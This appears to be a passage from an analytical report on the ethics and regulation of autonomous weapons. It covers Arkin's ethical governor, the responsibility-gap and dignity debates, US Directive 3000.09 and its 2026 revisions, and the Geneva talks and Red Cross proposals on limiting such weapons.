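2. **Prohibitions.** If any prohibition applies, the attack stops. No prohibition rules out attacking this convoy, though some will rule out particular ways of doing it.
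3. **Obligations.** A lawful attack must also be one that the mission's orders require. Here an order says that the aircraft must engage enemy convoys. Without such an order, it would fly on.
4. **Collateral damage.** The governor picks the most effective weapon, a 500-pound guided bomb, and tries different release points. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, then looks for the one that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings.
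5. **Permission or refusal.** The governor compares the expected harm with a table of limits. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it refuses.

| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The convoy has an importance of 2. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

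The limits and weapon data were invented for the demonstration, but they show how much moral judgement the code contains. The governor stops searching at the first weapon that passes, so it never checks whether a smaller one would have spared the taxi. In the demonstration, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a convoy and could harm civilians 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could harm them only within 20 feet. Firing all four of the aircraft's Hellfires would have had a 59 per cent chance if each shot was independent. The programmer who chose the search order made a moral judgement about whether to accept that lower chance to protect the people in the taxi.

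### Signing for the mission and overriding the governor

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor" through which the operator must accept responsibility before the aircraft takes off. It first checks the operator's identity and training, then shows each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept the obligations one by one, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and finally type their name to take responsibility for the mission.

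During the mission, an operator could reverse the governor's verdict.

| Governor's verdict | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

One person can cancel an attack immediately. If the system refuses to fire, overriding the refusal takes two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, who each send a separate code. The operator must first read and tick off every rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against this kind of override and suggest that designers might leave it out, so that the robot can only err by holding its fire.

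The table has a flaw if engineers implement it literally, because a single signal reverses whatever the current verdict is. Suppose the operator cancels the attack on the convoy, then an ambulance arrives and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". If the operator's signal is still on, the second row applies and the weapon can fire. The two-person check might catch this, but separate signals for "stop" and "release" would be safer.

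In the laboratory's trial of the advisor, an experimenter played the user, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The trial did not show that seeing them would make operators behave more lawfully. An operator could click through the screens as quickly as an analyst approves a target.

### The case for machines over soldiers

Arkin hypothesises that robots could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he does not claim they would behave perfectly. He thinks soldiers set a low standard. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, which included damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians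 with dignity and respect. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians, and losing a teammate was also linked to more violations.

The most persuasive part of Arkin's argument is that robots would not shoot out of fear. A soldier who sees a car speeding towards a checkpoint may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a robot can wait because an army can accept losing a machine. Robots also would not act out of revenge, and Arkin expects them to combine information from more sensors than a person could follow.

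Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 also gives his argument some support. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, and waiting might have saved the aircraft.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin suggests that if robots did kill fewer civilians, there might be a moral duty to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument for using precision-guided weapons in cities. He wants robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, mainly in wars between states. He also supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and says he would not oppose a ban if international society chose one.

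This is a serious argument, but his evidence is mostly about the failings of soldiers and shows little about how robots would perform. Some of it also weakens his case. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have questioned that study, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots would remove that restraint as well as their anger. The 2023 article *Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related objection that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and that routine, authorised killing by machine wears down moral restraint.

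A governor would also do little to prevent harm that comes from policy. Israeli officers said their army accepted a certain number of civilian deaths for each junior militant. If a commander entered that number, the governor would apply it consistently and without emotion. Arkin and colleagues say a robot should refuse an unlawful order, but it could recognise such an order only if somebody had encoded a rule against it.

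### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow rejects blaming the programmers, the officer who ordered the aircraft's use, or the machine. The more the machine makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame the programmers or the officer, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. The officer could accept the blame anyway, but *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow as saying that this would sometimes mean blaming officers for actions they had no control over.

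Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He believes we owe an enemy at least this much respect, and that the dead person's family is entitled to know who was responsible and why. Using a weapon that makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible would therefore be unethical. He says requiring human approval solves the problem for now, but armies will face pressure to drop this requirement as battles get faster.

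Arkin replies that his robots are not autonomous in Sparrow's sense. They have no goals of their own, and people can read the rules that govern their use of force. The design excludes neural networks from the ethical components and allows no learned changes to the rules during a mission. The signatures show who authorised the mission, and Arkin would also hold the people who wrote and translated the rules responsible for their part.

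Other philosophers respond to the responsibility gap in other ways. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2016) deny in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

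Arkin's reply works for the governor's rules but not for the target identification they depend on. Sparrow accepts that weapons with only limited independence, such as cruise missiles, raise no new problem of responsibility. But a governor built today would probably rely on a neural network to identify targets, and that network could fail in ways that neither its programmers nor the commander foresaw. The operator would understand the rules, but she would also have accepted responsibility for a classifier she did not understand. Her acceptance would provide somebody to punish, but it wouldn't give her any more control or a better explanation for the victim's family.

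### Human dignity

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that people have a duty not to let machines initiate lethal force on their own. He says a person must judge whether the killing is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". In his view, an automated process cannot give a human life the consideration it is due, however good the outcome. *Autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018), a Red Cross blog post, collects similar claims. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called using unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity".

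Arkin answers that humans commit atrocities too. A civilian shot by an angry soldier has not died with more dignity than one killed by a robot's mistake, and it would be odd to accept more civilian deaths so that humans do the killing. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

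Asaro's version is stronger than the general appeal to dignity because he identifies what is missing, a person who considers the particular case. It is also very demanding. A gunner who shells a map reference may know nothing about the people there, but his officer has at least decided that the attack is legitimate. Arkin's operator makes that decision about enemy convoys in general, hours before anyone has seen this convoy or the taxi beside it. Asaro's argument will not persuade people who think a general decision is enough, and I see no experiment that could settle the disagreement.

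### Whether code can capture the laws of war

Two rules cause most of the difficulty. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, point out that the law offers no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) adds that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions.

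Sharkey and Suchman divide proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that do the least damage, which the governor's search attempts to do. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth the civilian lives at all. In the demonstration, the governor looked up someone else's answer to the hard problem in a table, which listed "low" damage as acceptable for a target of importance 2.

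They also object to Arkin's vocabulary. His wider design includes "guilt", a number that rises after each apparent violation until the robot can no longer fire. A plainer name such as "weapons disabler" would not suggest that the machine has a conscience, and might stop politicians from trusting it too much.

In his chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin acknowledges that ethical rules tend to be abstract and imprecise, and that they often conflict in particular situations. He would therefore limit the robots to narrow situations. A robot that hunts tanks in open desert doesn't need a complete theory of who is a civilian, and it can hold its fire whenever its rules give no clear answer.

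That reply works best for prohibitions that engineers can define by location and distance. Another demonstration is based on a 2006 decision not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In it, the governor blocks an attack because the fighters are near a cemetery. The rule is cruder than the law, which lets a protected site lose its protection in some circumstances, but the rule's mistakes are on the cautious side. The US Naval Postgraduate School has used a similar approach to keep underwater vehicles out of forbidden areas.

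Arkin's approach works much less well for proportionality, because no sensor measures military advantage. A modern language model could probably apply a loosely worded rule to a described scene better than the prototype's simple logic program. But people could not inspect the model's reasoning line by line, so the design would lose one of its main answers to Sparrow.

### Reliable perception

Every step after the first depends on accurate evidence. Arkin's team assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible and built the governor to act on it. If the perception software classifies a school bus as a military truck with high certainty, the governor could follow every rule correctly and still permit an attack on children. The governor could not have saved the student pilot near the air base either, because the radar would have identified the aircraft as a drone.

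Sharkey and Suchman wrote in 2013 that a robot's sensors could detect that something was a human, but not much else. Their example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars it doesn't recognise as friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar beside an anti-aircraft gun from one on the roof of a hospital.

Machine vision has improved greatly since then, and Arkin was right to expect progress. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that behave more morally than people, though he lists recognising the wounded and those who have surrendered among the unsolved problems. Better cameras will help robots recognise a raised white flag, but they will help less in telling whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or a guard, which depends on what he intends and whom he serves.

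Raising the certainty threshold for firing could make a robot less likely to attack the wrong target, but the robot would also miss more real ones. The threshold helps only if the software's certainty estimates are reliable where the army uses it, and enemies would have good reason to disguise themselves as whatever the robot spares.

### What accuracy would settle

If engineers built a robot that identified people and objects more reliably than any soldier, even in unfamiliar places, the objection about perception would no longer apply. Much of the objection about distinction would also no longer apply, because Arkin's standard is whether the robot does better than soldiers, who also misjudge intentions. Lawyers would still have to decide what the robot should count as taking part in the fighting.

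The responsibility gap would shrink, because a commander who knows how a weapon behaves can fairly answer for using it, as she does with artillery. Some deaths would still come from rare failures that nobody could have foreseen, but Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

Accuracy would not settle the hard problem of proportionality, because there is no agreed correct answer to score the robot against. Nor would it answer Asaro's objection that no person considered the case. A supporter of Arkin could say that the lives saved matter more, but that would be a reason to override the dignity argument, not a refutation of it.

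No army seems to have tested the idea in this way. After finishing the project, Arkin told the technology journalist Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design. In 2017 he thought battlefield use of ethical autonomy was probably a decade or two away.

### Limits without control, and control without limits

Arkin's team also modelled a case from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb. Two die, and the pilot is then told to kill the third, who is wounded. Humans had full control of the helicopter, and they probably violated the laws of war. A governor with a rule against attacking the wounded might have blocked the shot.

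A weapon can also keep its ethical limits after people lose contact with it. If the convoy-hunting aircraft lost its radio link, nobody could stop it or tell it that the convoy was carrying refugees. The governor would still keep its bombs away from the hospital, but the only human control left would be the orders people had given before take-off.

Engineers can therefore provide one without the other, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. The two conflict only when a person orders something that the limits forbid. A stop button never causes that conflict, so Arkin's design can give it to a single operator without weakening any rule. An override that releases the weapon does cause it, so designers have to choose whether to include one. If they do, two determined people can use the robot to break the law. If they don't, the operator cannot correct a rule that is wrong, and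 the people who wrote the rules make the final decision. In Arkin's design those people work for the armed forces, but a commercial supplier may also want a say, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

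## US Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Arkin wanted to build ethical rules into the weapon itself, but governments have mostly written rules for the people who design, approve and use weapons. They disagree about how strict those rules should be. US Directive 3000.09 does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. In November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to work on an international text for two more years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

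The US Defense Department first issued the directive in November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the first major update. It grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and new paragraphs on ethical principles. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news report, attributes the update to changes in technology, the security environment and the department's structure, and describes the core of the policy as unchanged.

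### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, however advanced the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

The air base's launcher would be semi-autonomous if it waited for the operator to press the button, and operator-supervised if it fired after a countdown unless she cancelled. Under this policy, a weapon with a human on the loop is therefore still an autonomous weapon.

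The semi-autonomous category is broad. Software may find and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as an operator decides which individual target or "specific target group" to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The definition sets no standard for how much the operator must know, so an operator who presses the button eight seconds after a red symbol appears has still selected a target.

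The directive excludes some military systems, including cyberweapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, is therefore probably excluded too, even though its recommendations can greatly influence what an army attacks.

### What a designer has to do

The phrase about human judgement comes with several more specific duties.

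- The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.
- The controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do. They must also report the system's status and offer a clear way to switch functions on and off.
- The people responsible must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
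- Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, and follow MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that grades software by its authority.
- AI in the weapon must comply with the department's five ethical principles. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

An engineer can turn the first duty into a testable requirement, such as "the munition shall disarm itself 30 minutes after launch". "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is much harder to test, because the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum for how long operators must have to decide or what they must know. In a 2018 paper, the US government said the term is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

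The directive also doesn't specify when the judgement must happen. Before development starts, reviewers must check that a weapon's design allows for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes". A commander who studies an area, concludes that it contains only enemy vehicles and launches a weapon into it has arguably exercised judgement over every attack that follows. Van Diggelen and colleagues would call this prior control.

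The directive requires a design that allows human judgement. Whether anyone exercises that judgement depends on separate duties, which include training operators and using weapons with "appropriate care" and within the law. An army could meet the design requirement but still give each operator too many weapons to supervise.

The directive does assign officials to turn its principles into engineering requirements. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, that official and the department's AI chief must derive testable requirements from the ethical principles. These are the right people for the job, but until they finish, a designer has to decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon.

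### Testing duties

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification and validation, then realistic trials against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A realistic trial inland might have revealed that the air base classifier relied on the echo of waves.

For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After any weapon is changed, they must also test that its critical safety features still work. These two duties can conflict. If an enemy paints its drones to look like birds, staff at the base will want a retrained classifier within days, but it may make new mistakes on light aircraft, and testers need time to find those mistakes.

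The directive defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield, so a designer can't dismiss an accident as the crew's mistake. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the directive explicitly rules out doing this by never firing. Arkin, more cautiously, suggested a robot that could err only by holding its fire. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" from testing but gives no failure rate. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

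### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting the weapon into operational use. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering for the second.

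In the first review, the officials examine the design and plans to check that the weapon allows human judgement, keeps attacks within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. In the second, they check results, including whether operators have demonstrated that they can exercise judgement with the actual controls and training. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again.

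Four kinds of weapon are exempt.

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against very fast or massed attacks, and whose targets are "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

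Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and the department's ordinary approvals, and the programme should record why the exemption applies. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for non-exempt weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

The exemption for defending bases and crews would probably cover both the air base's countdown launcher and Patriot in automatic mode when it protects a base. Three senior officials would therefore have to approve a new weapon that hunts tanks, but not the kind of system that shot down the British Tornado. The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles, but aircraft also count as equipment, and the wording doesn't require the target to be uncrewed.

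Nobody outside the department knows how much difference the review has made. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the risks and cites a 2019 study for Congress that identified no weapon that had gone through the process. It also reports that when campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The department may have avoided designs that needed review, used the exemptions or kept its reviews secret. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notification of any waiver.

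Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that experts thought the revision clarified an obscure procedure but still banned no weapons. This seems right. The review supports accountability by making senior people sign their names to a weapon's approval, but those same people can override any ethical limit it sets.

### Doctrine, memorandum, bill and command in 2026

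In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its doctrine for choosing targets. It has not published the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's story. The doctrine's chapter on future systems describes a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, where AI would initiate actions while people monitor it. It also suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

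The same edition has more on reducing harm to civilians than the last one, and warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. According to Bloomberg, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply any. Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place for those guidelines.

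On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to finish the update and called for a new review every year. The updated policy has to support "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is weaker than full human control because it doesn't require the person to understand the system or to act in time.

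The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so the update could keep it, define it or drop it. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's support for constitutional rights is only nominal. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. In July 2026, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for modest changes to the definitions.

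The department does not appear to have published the update by 4 December, three months after the deadline. It could have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change. Unless the department has issued the update, the 2023 text remains in force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put parts of the policy into law in a draft defence bill it finished on 10 June, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill keeps the phrase about appropriate judgement and adds detail about what it involves. Systems must let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack, and must have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They must also give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data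 and logic behind each choice of target.

Engineers could work with that list, and investigators could use the records to help determine why a weapon selected its target. The bill would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement, create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate Senate bill, it would not ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets.

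The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the armed services. A four-star officer would lead it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The next day the Army ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

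A memo of 30 November set out the next steps. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives these dates:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
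| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise the command. In National Law Review's view, the president can create it under existing law, but its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on support in Congress. The memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

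The command could strain the review, even though it would not change the directive. Its stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. If many of them are autonomous, the same few officials will have far more weapons to examine, with fewer testers to help. The software reviewers whom He and colleagues studied faced a similar problem.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants limits that a senior official could not waive. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in a statement on 21 November, the committee urged states to adopt a binding instrument prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. States would also restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons, presumably by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long.

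The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

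### The Geneva conference

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

Supporters of a treaty had made some progress before the convention's review conference in November. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status (Anews, 2026, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to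 conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, and the talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also reports a majority in favour, with the United States and Russia against.

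Much of the final argument was about the word "negotiate". Russia refused to accept it, so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the deadline as 2028. The experts will consider how existing law applies to these weapons and whether it needs developing. They will also recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

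Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that a British minister promised "context-appropriate" human involvement, which is about as flexible as the American wording.

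Nakamitsu is right that the agreement leaves room for a treaty, but the agreement gives opponents no reason to accept one. Any of them can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined that ban, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might also bind mainly the countries least likely to build them. The treaty could still influence what other armies and their suppliers consider acceptable.

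The United States and China reached a vaguer understanding the same week. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that he didn't say whether a person must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. His wording might allow a commander to approve a whole campaign once and leave the targets to software. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits.

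### The case for a flexible standard

Supporters of a flexible standard can point to how much weapons differ. A gun that destroys missiles, a torpedo that follows a ship and a drone that searches a city for fighters don't need the same kind of supervision. A rule that fixed one level of human involvement would be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone. Under a standard that requires "appropriate" human involvement, reviewers can demand much more of it for the drone than for the gun.

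The speed of attacks strengthens the case against requiring a person to approve every shot. Such a rule would leave ships and bases exposed to any attack that was fast or large enough, and their crews also have a claim to protection. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns shows the drawback of insisting on permission.

Another difficulty is that if the law required constant supervision, an enemy could disable a weapon by jamming its radio link. Britain wants autonomous weapons partly because they can operate in contested areas, where an enemy may do this. Technology also changes faster than treaties. The department can update a policy it reviews every year to address a new kind of failure, whereas 128 countries may take a decade to agree on a treaty amendment.

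Autonomous weapons are also subject to the laws of war already, so the worst uses are illegal with or without a special treaty.

### The case for a firm standard

The main argument on the other side is that, as Anews explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, it is hard to see how a commander can respect distinction and proportionality, or take precautions to protect civilians. General law may forbid the worst uses, but it gives engineers no indication of how much uncertainty is too much.

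Predictability would also narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap. Limits on a weapon's operating time and area reduce how much a commander has to foresee, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would mean that commanders never had to take responsibility for using one.

Under the directive, the department that wants a weapon also judges whether its level of human judgement is appropriate. It can waive the review, and a president can order a new policy within 90 days. Even if the present officials are careful, a rule that depends on them offers little reassurance to another country or to a later government. A treaty would be harder to change during a war, when the pressure to loosen the rules is greatest.

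A national policy also does not restrict other users. The UN human rights office has warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on manufacture could make these weapons harder to obtain, even for groups that ignore the law and would ignore a treaty.

Verification is the weakest part of the case for firm rules. An inspector can count missiles, but the same drone may wait for an operator to choose a target in one software mode and attack on its own in another. An army could promise never to use the second mode, then switch it on during a war. Records of each target, like those in the Senate committee's bill, would help investigators afterwards if the army handed them over.

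The two sides disagree most about whether there are weapons that no official should be able to approve. Each tends to argue against an extreme version of the other's position. The Red Cross does not propose to ban every weapon that fires faster than a person can think, and the US directive sets real duties for engineers.

### One gun and one loitering munition

Some warships carry a gun that destroys incoming missiles. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew turns on the gun's automatic mode when it expects an attack. The gun then fires at any object that approaches the ship within set limits of speed and direction, unless somebody stops it.

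Under the directive, the gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It protects a crewed ship from fast attacks by materiel, so it needs no senior review. The Red Cross proposal would probably allow it too, because the gun attacks objects, covers a small area, and operates only when the crew decides to turn it on. Its restrictions might require the crew to switch the gun off near civil air routes, or to set the minimum target speed high enough to exclude helicopters. Missile defence is the best example in favour of the flexible standard, but it gives little reason to reject the Red Cross proposal. It does count against the stricter demand that a person judge every attack, which is closer to Asaro's view.

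A loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and dives into it, is harder to classify. If an operator sees a column of enemy tanks on a video feed and sends the munition to attack it, the directive treats the attack as semi-autonomous because she has chosen a specific group. The munition may lock on after launch, provided that the army's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen tanks are in view when its seeker switches on. If the column has moved and other vehicles have taken its place, the attack still fits the definition, but the munition may hit vehicles the operator didn't choose.

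Suppose a commander orders the same munition to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for an hour and destroy any tank of a certain model. A tank model is a class of target, not a specific group, so the munition is autonomous and needs both senior reviews. It would need them as soon as the designers included this mode, even if the army planned to use it rarely.

The commander may have checked the square carefully before launch and seen only enemy armour. But a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross it in 12 minutes, so for most of the hour the munition may be flying over people she has never seen. Their safety then depends on whether its classifier can distinguish a bus from a tank in that landscape and weather. The reviewers would have to consider this risk, and could insist on a shorter flight or a smaller area, or approve the weapon as it is.

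Under the Red Cross proposal, the answer depends on whether the munition counts as "unpredictable". One government might accept a classifier that had passed thousands of tests, while another might reject any neural network that its engineers could not explain. Until a legal instrument defines the word, the firm standard leaves nearly as much room for interpretation here as the flexible one. The experts who meet over the next two years could help most by agreeing on limits on time, area and target that an engineer can test.

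The Senate committee's bill would add another problem by requiring that operators be able to intervene. The designer can program the munition to break off its attack if the enemy jams the link, which protects the bus but lets jamming defeat the weapon, or to continue without supervision.

| Weapon and use | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires at incoming missiles, with a crew able to stop it | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Probably allowed, with restrictions |
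| Munition sent against a tank column that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous, exempt from senior review | Probably outside the rules on autonomous weapons |
| Munition that searches for one model of tank | Autonomous, needs two senior reviews | Restricted, or prohibited if unpredictable |
| Munition that searches for people | Autonomous, needs two senior reviews | Prohibited |

The standards differ most clearly if the army retrains the munition to attack people who appear to be carrying rifles. The directive would require new reviews because the targets have changed, but three officials could approve the weapon if they were satisfied with its testing, legality and controls. The Red Cross would prohibit it however well it performed in tests.

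## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its AI

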